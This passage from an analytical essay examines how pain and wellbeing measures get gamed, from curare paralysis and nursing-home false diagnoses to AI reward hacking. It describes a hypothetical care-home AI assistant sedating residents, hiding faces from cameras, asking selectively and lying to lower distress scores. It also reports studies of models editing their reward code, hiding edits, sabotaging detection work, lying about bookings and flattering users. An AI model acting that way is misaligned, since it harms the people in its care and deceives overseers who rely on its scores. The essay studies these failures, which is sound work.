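Paralysis makes a behavioural pain score even less informative. *Nociception level index variations in ICU*, a pilot study in intensive care, included patients who were paralysed and deeply sedated. Their behavioural score was 3, the lowest possible, in all 20 readings before a painful stimulus and all 30 during it, while a physiological index of the body's response to injury rose from an average of 9.3 to 32.6. These patients may have felt nothing, since the body can respond to injury without conscious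 pain. But their behavioural score would have been 3 even if they had been in severe pain, so the researchers left it out of their analysis. An assistant rewarded for low behavioural scores could get the lowest score for every patient by paralysing them all.

### Paralysis mistaken for anaesthesia

Doctors and scientists made this mistake long before they had electronic monitors. Physiologists in the 1870s used curare, a paralysing poison from the Amazon, to keep animals still during experiments. Many believed it was also an anaesthetic. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a history of the 1875 British Royal Commission on animal experiments, describes evidence that it was not. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had kept the poison out of one limb of a frog and found that the limb still reacted when he pricked it. He also cited survivors of curare poisoning, who said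 they had been conscious throughout.

George Henry Lewes told the commission that he did not believe in conscious sensation without motion, which would mean that a paralysed animal could not suffer. George Hoggan, a doctor who had worked in Bernard's laboratory, called curare a "sham anæsthetic". He thought experimenters preferred it because a real anaesthetic needed an assistant to keep giving it. Emanuel Klein admitted that he used anaesthetics only for his own convenience, to stop animals from scratching him or disturbing him with their cries. For that purpose curare works as well as an anaesthetic and is less trouble, much as silencing a resident takes the care-home assistant less effort than treating her.

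An Act of 1876 prohibited using curare as an anaesthetic, but *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (1904) quotes a professor who still maintained that large doses abolished sensation. When anaesthetists began using curare on patients in the 1930s and 1940s, some gave it with only a local anaesthetic or no anaesthetic at all.

The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* recounts how the anaesthetist Scott Smith tested whether curare removes awareness by having colleagues paralyse him with a purified form of the drug in January 1946. He answered their questions by moving his limbs for as long as he could, and he felt pain when they tested for it. In an interview thirty years later, he remembered choking and feeling as if he were drowning. Smith was only one subject, but his remaining fully aware is enough to refute the claim that the drug always removes awareness.

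Babies suffered from a related error. A report from the 1980s, cited in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, found that 77% of newborns who had an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart received muscle relaxants alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Jeffrey Lawson, who weighed less than two pounds, had this operation. AVMA's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001) reports that he was given only the muscle relaxant pancuronium. Los Angeles Times' *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies* explains that many doctors believed newborns' brains were too immature to feel much. Doctors did not necessarily think that the relaxant relieved pain, but it stopped the struggling that might have convinced them that newborns felt it.

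Better evidence came from signs that the relaxant did not suppress. In the mid-1980s Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues studied 16 premature babies who had the operation under nitrous oxide, only some of whom also received the painkiller fentanyl. The babies who did not receive it had higher stress hormone levels for up to 24 hours and more complications afterwards. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia for babies wherever possible.

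### Training an AI on smiles

Facial expressions can also mislead a system built to detect happiness. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then give more powerful machines this learned recognition as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machines had been doing.

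Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, objected that other things would satisfy the same objective. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) reproduces an exchange in which he suggested a drug he called "euphoride" and vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. He added that the scheme would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the objection, he imagined a galaxy filled with molecular smiley faces.

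Hibbard thought this unfair. In *Reply to AIRisk* he pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He expected a superintelligent machine to recognise expressions better than any person can, so such pictures would not fool it.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine's ability to distinguish two things doesn't establish which one its makers wanted. A superintelligence would see that a smiley face is not a person, but its training examples may not show whether the smiley face counts as happy. He seems right. Hibbard could add smiley faces to the examples as negative cases, but he would have to think of every other substitute too. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky repeats that such a system might at first make real people smile, which would look like proof that the method works.

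This problem can arise in the care home without a superintelligence or molecular machinery. Better recognition of people would not expose the deception, because a resident whose face has gone slack is still a person. Hibbard's inclusion of voices and body language helps, because an assistant would then have to suppress several signs at once, but sedation and paralysis do that.

### How software reads pain from a face

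Most automated pain-reading systems build on the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into numbered muscle movements called action units. A widely used formula, published by Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon in 2008, adds up the movements that most often accompany pain:

$$\text{Pain score}=\text{brow lowering}+\max(\text{cheek raising},\ \text{lid tightening})+\max(\text{nose wrinkling},\ \text{upper-lip raising})+\text{eye closure}$$

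Eye closure scores 0 or 1 and the other movements each score from 0 to 5, so the maximum is 16. If the woman with the abscess lowers her brow (3), raises her cheeks (4), lifts her upper lip (3) and shuts her eyes (1), her score is 11. A drug that prevents every movement except eye closure would lower her score to 1.

The formula can also score pleasure as pain. A broad smile raises the cheeks, so a resident laughing at a joke can score 3 or 4. An assistant rewarded for low scores would then have a reason to avoid making her laugh, because a blank face scores lower. Software trained on whole faces may learn to recognise smiles, but only if its training data label them as free of pain.

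High accuracy can be misleading in pain detection. Researchers have trained many systems on a public collection of 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain. About 83% of those frames have a pain score of 0, so a program that always reported no pain would be right about 83% of the time while missing every frame that showed pain.

Software does well at some narrower tasks. Marian Bartlett and colleagues reported in 2014 that a computer could distinguish real from faked expressions of pain with 85% accuracy, whereas people reached only 55% after training. The participants had put an arm in ice water or pretended to be in pain, so the computer was comparing real grimaces with faked ones and could not detect pain in someone who wasn't grimacing.

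PainChek adds a carer's checklist to its face-reading software. In an early validation study in Australian care homes, its scores correlated at about 0.88 with Abbey Pain Scale scores, a closer match than Sampson and colleagues found with PAINAD. But carers also complete the Abbey scale by watching the resident, so both could miss the same hidden pain.

The checklist makes PainChek harder to fool than a camera alone. PainChek scores run from 0 to 42, where 0–6 means no pain, 7–11 mild pain and 12–15 moderate pain. If a resident scores 12, with six points from her face and six from the checklist, freezing her face lowers her score to 6 and changes her rating from moderate pain to none. If she had scored 20, with the same six points from her face, her score would fall to 14, which still counts as moderate pain.

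| What the assistant arranges | How the reading falls | What happens to the pain |
|---|---|---|
| Injections of botulinum toxin in the forehead | The brow can't lower | A toothache is unaffected |
| An antipsychotic that stiffens the face, a known side effect | Every facial movement becomes smaller | Little or no relief |
| Ratings only while the resident lies still | Pain that comes with movement doesn't show | None of it goes away |
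| A camera position that hides half of her face | The software misses movements or finds no face | No change |

The last row matters most if the software scores a missing face as 0. A developer can record the score as missing instead, but then the home's average covers only the residents the camera can see, and the assistant can lower it by hiding those in the most pain.

### False diagnoses in American nursing homes

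People working under a similar measure have also gamed it by leaving residents out of the average. The US measure of antipsychotic use excludes residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, because these are accepted reasons for giving the drugs. A nursing home could therefore improve its figure by recording a schizophrenia diagnosis, whether or not the resident had the condition.

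If 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, the measure is 20%. If the home records schizophrenia for eight of those 20, they leave both the numerator and the denominator, and the measure falls to 12 out of 92, or 13%, even though all 20 residents are still on the drugs.

The federal inspector general checked the homes' records against residents' medical bills. In a 2021 report, the office found that nearly a third of the residents recorded as having schizophrenia in 2018 had no Medicare claim for treatment of it. In 2022 it reported that the number of residents with such an unsupported diagnosis rose by 194% between 2015 and 2019. These diagnoses were concentrated in some homes, and in 99 of them at least a fifth of all residents had one.

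A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, because a doctor may have treated someone for years without billing under that code. But schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, so it is hard to see why so many people in their eighties would be newly diagnosed. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that one in nine nursing home residents had a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with about one in 150 people in the general population. Some of that gap is expected, because people with severe mental illness are more likely to need a nursing home.

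CMS, the agency behind the measure, began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses in January 2023. If auditors find a pattern of false coding, CMS cuts the home's rating for quality measures to one star for six months, which also lowers its overall rating. In 2025 CMS announced that the measure would use Medicare and Medicaid claims as well as the homes' own assessments, so a home could no longer hide a prescription just by leaving it off its assessment. The measure still exempts residents diagnosed with schizophrenia, which is necessary because people who really have the illness may need the drugs.

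The claims are a useful check because the pharmacy has to record the drug to get paid, whatever the nursing home would prefer. In the invented care home, the dentist's invoice could serve the same purpose, as long as the assistant doesn't also process the invoices.

### When an AI changes its own score

The nursing homes falsified one of the facts that went into their score but left the formula unchanged. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI systems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent can tamper with the reward function, the rule that converts information into a score, or with the input to that function.

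In the care home, the assistant would be tampering with the function if it rewrote the averaging software so that a 7 counted as a 1. It would be tampering with the input if it entered a 1 for the woman with the abscess. Locking the software prevents the first kind of tampering but not the second. Everitt and colleagues propose different remedies for each.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already analysed input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its surroundings, which the agent can program to change everything it observes in any way it likes. They asked what four kinds of ideally intelligent agent would do with the box.

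An agent that maximises reward would program the box to always show the highest reward. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would make the box show that it had reached the goal. An agent that wants to predict its observations accurately would choose a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four agents, only the one that seeks new knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, because false observations would teach it nothing about the world.

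The third agent resembles an assistant that minimises the boundless-care expression but has no preference for people being well. The fourth agent is not a safe alternative, because an assistant that only wanted knowledge might find the untreated abscess interesting. Ring and Orseau's argument also concerns idealised agents with unlimited computing power, so it shows what an objective favours but not how likely a real system is to discover such a trick.

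Hibbard responded in 2012 by proposing that the agent compute its reward from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. The assistant's reward would then depend on how comfortable it believes the woman is, so knowingly blinding its own camera would not increase that reward. The proposal still requires a model that represents her comfort correctly.

### Language models with access to their graders

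Experiments have measured how often language models behave this way. An early one, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), first trained a model on a series of easier tasks that rewarded flattery and other kinds of gaming, then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

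In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), David Africa and Hans Ting had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work on three tasks. When a model's own grade determined its reward, the model gave itself much higher grades without becoming more accurate. The inflation was worst in summarising, where it is harder to say what counts as a good answer. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the inflation shrank, though the models remained somewhat overconfident.

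An assistant that rates residents' distress would be more like the summariser than like a model doing arithmetic, because nobody can look up the correct rating. In these experiments, training reinforced generous grades without the model needing a plan to deceive anyone. It would likewise reinforce low distress ratings from an assistant that both cares for a resident and rates her distress.

More capable models have gamed graders without being specifically trained to do so. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster. It searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned it as its own and disabled a step the grader needed to time the program properly.

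METR found gaming in 39 of o3's 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a set of mostly software tasks. A likely reason is that the whole scoring function was visible to o3 in the research tasks. If so, an assistant that can read the averaging software is more dangerous than one that can't. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and the answer was no every time, so the failure was not a simple misunderstanding of the instructions.

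Gaming a grader may also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods could work. One method was to add a file that made the testing software report every test as passed. After the model learned to cheat, the researchers asked it to help with a project on detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

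The researchers had told the model how to cheat, so 12% is not an estimate for ordinary products. The result still matters for the care home, because an operator might ask the same assistant to write the program that checks its logs. An assistant that has learned to falsify those logs might write a poor check.

### An AI system's own distress

The same problem would arise if an AI system could itself suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that making AI systems serve human values could easily involve mistreating any that merit moral consideration. One way to do so would be to train a system not to express distress. Developers have a legitimate reason for such training, because a language model learns from human writing and may describe pain that it doesn't feel, which can mislead or upset users. But the training targets the model's output, so the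 absence of reported distress afterward is no evidence that anything else about the model has changed. Its earlier reports were also weak evidence of suffering, because the model may have been reproducing patterns in human writing. A developer who wants to know whether a system can suffer should therefore keep records of its answers from before this training, and look for evidence in internal workings that the training did not target.

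## Changing what people say about how they feel

Paralysis misled the anaesthesia monitor, but the volunteers could still describe what they had felt, and their descriptions were better evidence than their faces or the monitor's readings. The operator of the care home might therefore score the assistant on what residents say about their comfort, at least for those who can answer. The score would then depend less on faces, which drugs can slacken and cameras can miss. But the assistant talks with the residents every day, so it can influence what they say.

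### Why self-report comes first

Everyone else can only infer what the woman with the abscess feels, so researchers test other pain measures against self-report when people can give it. Self-report can also convey things that facial expressions don't. The patients who still felt pain after frontal surgery but no longer minded it could convey that only in words.

People are usually asked to rate their pain from 0 to 10. According to *Pain is vital in resuscitation in trauma*, such scales are valid and reliable for evaluating treatment, although they don't capture pain comprehensively, and anxiety and depression influence the answer. They work best for comparing one person's ratings over time. If a patient says 7 before a painkiller and 3 an hour later, the drug has probably helped. But two patients who both say 7 may be feeling quite different pain.

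Some people also report less than they feel. *Pain in an Internal Medicine Ward*, a study in a Portuguese hospital, notes that older people tend to complain less even when they are in pain. Doctors know that reports vary for such reasons, and some look for a more objective sign. *Inpatient pain assessment and decision-making in internal medicine and general surgery residents* found that trainee doctors commonly used vital signs to check a patient's account, which the researchers consider potentially problematic. An AI assistant could easily defeat that check with a beta blocker, which slows the pulse but does not relieve a toothache.

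### Four ways to move an answer

The assistant can discourage an honest answer. If it mentions that high ratings mean extra work for a carer the woman likes, or that residents with low ratings go on the garden outing, she has a reason to say 3. It can also pressure her unintentionally, because she depends on it for company and may not want to disappoint it.

The assistant can also choose whom to ask. If 60 residents would rate their distress at 2 and 40 would rate it at 7, the average is 4. If the assistant skips half of the unhappy group, the average falls to 3.25 even though nobody feels any different. The models that left out the rating link for belligerent customers used the same method.

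Answers also depend on when people are asked, because remembered pain isn't the sum of the pain felt at each moment. In a trial published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to a normal procedure or a longer one, in which the tip of the instrument stayed in place for up to three extra minutes. The extra minutes were uncomfortable but milder than what came before, and patients who had the longer procedure remembered the whole thing as about a tenth less unpleasant. An assistant scored on remembered pain could therefore improve its score by adding a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure.

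Flattery and false reassurance can change the woman's rating by changing her mood or beliefs. The assistant might praise her courage whenever she gives a low rating, or tell her that the dentist has seen her X-ray and found nothing wrong. Reassurance is hard to classify because people who expect relief often feel less pain, even after a dummy pill, so her new rating of 4 could be honest. But the abscess is still spreading, and she has stopped asking for a dentist because the assistant lied to her.

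A slower method is to change what she expects or wants. After months of hearing that aches are normal at her age, she may say 2 and mean it. Researchers who study quality of life call such changes "response shift", and they distinguish a change in how a person uses the scale from a change in what the person values. If only her idea of a 7 has changed, she hurts as much as before. If she has stopped caring about the foods she can no longer chew, she may really be less unhappy, though she has lost something.

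With a perfect measure of suffering, an assistant could not improve its score by pressuring people to say they feel better or by asking selectively, because neither relieves suffering. Reassuring people or changing what they want would still sometimes improve the score, so these tactics are harder to rule out by measuring better.

### Pain as the fifth vital sign

American hospitals have tried judging care by what patients say about pain. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* traces the idea to James Campbell, a former president of the American Pain Society. In 1996 he proposed that staff regularly record pain along with the four classic vital signs, accept what patients reported, and act on it. The Veterans Health Administration adopted the idea in 1999. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*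 describes these standards as a well-intended response to widespread undertreatment, but one based partly on a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are.

CMS, the agency behind the antipsychotic measure, later used a survey of discharged patients, called HCAHPS, to help set what Medicare paid each hospital. *Virtual reality for management of pain in hospitalized patients* quotes two of the survey's pain questions: "how often was your pain well controlled?" and how often staff "did everything they could to help you with your pain". The survey had some protection against pressure and selective asking, because hospitals had to draw patients at random and CMS forbade them to tell patients which answers the hospital hoped for.

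Recording pain did not reliably lead to better treatment. *Cancer pain assessment and management* reports that many researchers could not show that numerical scoring improved treatment or outcomes. In one such study, published in 2006, Richard Mularski and colleagues compared 300 visits to a veterans' clinic before the policy with 300 afterwards and found no improvement in the quality of pain care. About half of the patients who reported substantial pain received no new treatment for it at that visit. Staff could record a score without treating the pain, so this could happen without anyone gaming the number.

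### The disputed link to opioids

Critics of the survey argued that it pushed doctors to prescribe opioids, and some clinicians agreed. *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* quotes one hospital doctor as saying that a hospital "does not get paid" if patients' pain is not well controlled. That overstates the incentive, since pain was one of several topics in the survey, and the survey affected only a small percentage of payments. But a doctor who believes it may still prescribe more opioids.

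The evidence that opioids improve satisfaction is weak. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* describes research on pain treatment and satisfaction in adults as mixed. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) compared 88 patients who had hip surgery before their hospital cut opioid prescribing with 25 who had it afterwards. Satisfaction scores did not change, but 25 patients are too few to rule out a modest fall.

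The timing also makes the payment link less likely to be a main cause. National opioid prescribing rose for many years before peaking in 2012, the year the payment programme began. The 2001 standards could have contributed to that rise, but so could drug companies' marketing and many other changes in the same period.

According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, CMS said there was "no empirical evidence of this effect" but removed pain from the payment formula anyway. ASA's *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016) quotes the rule's aim, "to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications". The replacement questions asked how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it, so a hospital could score perfectly just by having those conversations.

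In 2018 CMS proposed dropping even these questions out of what it called an "abundance of caution", as Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports. The agency first planned to drop them from January 2022. Congress then passed an opioid law that, according to HFMA's *Oct. 21-26* (2018), barred the government's hospital comparison website from using the answers from 2018 and 2019. CMS removed the questions for patients discharged from October 2019 onwards, explaining that they could still put pressure on staff to prescribe.

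If the critics were right, the failure differed from silencing. An opioid usually relieves pain after surgery, so a patient who said her pain was well controlled was telling the truth. The harm was addiction, which might appear months after she answered the survey. Dropping the question removed a possible reason to overprescribe, but also a reason to treat pain. The Joint Commission kept pain assessment and broadened it. In its standards for 2018, it called numerical scales alone inadequate and stressed how pain affects what a patient can do. In the care home, that would mean asking whether the woman can chew on her left side as well as how much it hurts.

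### Training a language model on approval

Hospital staff can respond to an incentive only as far as their time and consciences allow, whereas training can adjust a language model's behaviour over thousands of conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what models learn when users' approval is the reward. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, a training algorithm made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and replies that got a thumbs-down less likely, and the researchers used the updated model in the next round.

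The researchers built four settings. Users discussed a personal problem as if with a therapist, tried to book a ticket, asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip, for instance because of the weather. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

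At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with only a fraction of "gameable" users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When just 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouragement earned approval from gameable users and disapproval from the rest, so a model got the highest average approval by telling the two groups apart.

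In a home of 100 residents, 2% is two people. An inspector who interviewed ten residents at random would miss both about 81% of the time. Their answers would also barely change an average satisfaction score.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

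Another reason standard tests missed the behaviour is that they contained few of the cues that set it off. A model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them as it had before training. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Caring language in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good for the user.

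The experiment is limited because no real person took part and the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They concede that one of the settings was unrealistic. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues supported part of the result in 2024, when they found that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing human evaluators that its wrong answers were right. However, the evidence that models target vulnerable users still comes mainly from simulation.

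### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on real users' ratings. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

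The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, OpenAI's account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The users' approval could not have revealed the problem, because a model that has learned to win approval does well when users rate it. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking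 launches over behavioural concerns even when test results look good.

### What flattery does to the person

Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 11,587 queries and statements about personal matters. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some queries came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

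The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

| Compared with a critical reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
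| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the source more. Neither a warmer tone nor telling them that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to their judgement of the dispute.

The word "dependence" in the title overstates the evidence. After a single session, people who received flattering replies were 13% more willing to use the model again for similar questions. The companion-chatbot trials are better evidence on dependence because they followed people for weeks, although they didn't vary flattery. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, so criticism may have produced some of the difference by making people doubt themselves.

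The comparison with human judges is also open to dispute. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a 2026 letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments show cause and effect but questioned the method and its interpretation. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their results held when they used online crowdworkers as judges instead of the forum.

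None of these studies scored a model on reported distress, and a system rewarded for lowering it might learn different tactics from one rewarded for approval. In a conflict like those Cheng and colleagues studied, though, agreeing with the user would probably both win approval and lower reported distress. If a resident has quarrelled with her daughter and the assistant tells her that the daughter was unfair, she will feel better that evening but be less likely to telephone and make up.

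### Adaptive preferences

A person whose wishes have shrunk to fit her circumstances may give an honest answer that still misleads. The philosopher Jon Elster calls such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Elster's account, these preferences form without the person's awareness. He contrasts them with deliberate "character planning", which he associates with Stoic and Buddhist thought, so a resident who works at wanting less differs from one whose hopes faded because nobody came.

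Elster also suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. If a preference reverses as soon as the options change, it was probably an adaptation to the old options. The operator could offer the resident more visits from her daughter and see whether she wants them. If she does, her earlier contentment with one visit a month was not a good reason to limit her to one.

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with how such adaptation misleads anyone who measures welfare. He cites a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were a particularly deprived group, but only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers. Sen later pointed out that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where life expectancy was much lower. Education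 and access to doctors probably taught people in Kerala to notice illness and expect treatment. An assistant that minimized reported illness would therefore score better if it kept residents ignorant about their health.

Sen's point can be overused. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed people with serious disabilities, and more than half described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders may call this adaptation when they have misjudged what life with a disability is like. Anyone who dismisses a contented person's report needs evidence about how her contentment arose, more than a belief that they would not be content in her place.

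### Rewards that the system can influence

When the system itself causes the adaptation, the problem becomes one of incentives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover it. Ordinarily, a fixed function R scores each step. In their model the score also depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. A system that maximizes her satisfaction as she feels it at each moment maximizes

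$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where s is the state of the world, a is the system's action and H is the number of steps it plans for.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original standards, and each later one is worth +100 by the standards he then acquires. Over three steps the total is +100, which is enough to make converting him the best policy, although he would have objected at the start. They also prove more generally that, when there are two possible sets of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to bring about the new set if it is easier to satisfy in the long run.

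Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead won't spend months lowering a resident's expectations, but it may still tell her a comforting lie because it ignores the trust it will lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Why it is attractive | What can go wrong |
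|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system makes her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Hindsight often improves judgement | The system may have shaped the final judge |
| The person at the start | The system has not influenced her yet | Early mistakes become permanent |
| The person as she would have developed without the system | She can still change her mind | The system can't help her improve on that development |
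| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | It rules out influence | Almost any useful action may be forbidden |
| The person immediately after one action | Long manipulation doesn't pay | Quick manipulation still does |
| One privileged version of her, such as a well-informed one | It can correct errors | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version, each with a veto | Only clear improvements pass | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

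### Which self should judge?

The earlier self may not know what her later life will be like, though she seems the safest judge because the assistant has had no chance to influence her. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his first wish would push him into that life and keep him there.

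Dementia makes the earlier self's authority even more doubtful. Suppose a care home resident signed a statement refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. She now has dementia, enjoys her days, and has caught pneumonia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier, competent decision should govern because it expressed her view of her whole life. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied that carers owe more to the person in front of them, who may have no connection with those earlier values. An assistant scored by the earlier self's judgment would let the resident die, even though she is content now.

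The later self knows what the new life is like, but her approval means little if the assistant produced it. One possible compromise is for the operator to ask what the resident would want if she knew the relevant facts, including how her wishes came to change. This works well against false reassurance, since the woman would be unlikely to refuse a dentist if she knew about the abscess. It helps less when two informed people could reasonably want different lives. Someone also has to estimate what the resident would want if informed, and an assistant that makes the estimate can bias it.

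Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, every version of a person has a veto. A policy passes only if, in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. If the assistant could talk the woman into being terrified of dentists, that frightened version of her would veto her treatment. The operator would have to exclude versions that only manipulation could produce, and so would again have to decide what counts as manipulation.

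Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best outcome will work, but they point out that people often help one another acceptably without one. A carer can respect what a resident wants today, tell her the truth, and look into any large change in her wishes that makes the carer's job easier. Looking into such changes matters most when the carer is an AI assistant. The operator can let residents change their minds but not count a change as progress if the assistant helped cause it.

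### Training for well-being instead of approval

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a different reward. They argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. The user would pick a role for the system: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through, or a coach that challenges her. The system would briefly explain any disagreement, and she could always overrule it.

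To measure success, Anderson and colleagues suggest contacting users days or weeks later and asking about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. They would also use two established questionnaires. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures how much people agree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal."

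Those outcomes arrive too late and too rarely to guide training by themselves, so the paper describes three kinds of signal, in order of cost. Developers could reward individual replies that have features psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could compare whole conversations by their results, such as how much regret each user feels.

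Waiting before asking people how they feel helps against flattery and some false reassurance. A user who believed her flight was booked will find out at the airport that it wasn't, and the woman with the abscess will probably be in worse pain after three weeks. There is already evidence that immediate reactions are a poor guide. In a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Anderson and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

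Waiting to ask people how they feel does less to prevent bias in who answers. Follow-ups would be voluntary to protect privacy, and the people a system has harmed may be the least likely to reply. They may also feel pressure to give favorable answers if the system that advised them asks the questions.

Lasting changes in what people say about how they feel are harder to deal with. A later survey relies on the judgment of people whom the system has had more time to influence. A resident can come closer to her ideal life because her life improves or because she lowers her ideal. Measuring regret has a similar weakness, since a person who never learns that a dentist could have helped has nothing to regret. Measuring progress towards goals is safer if somebody records the goals beforehand, but those early goals may be mistaken.

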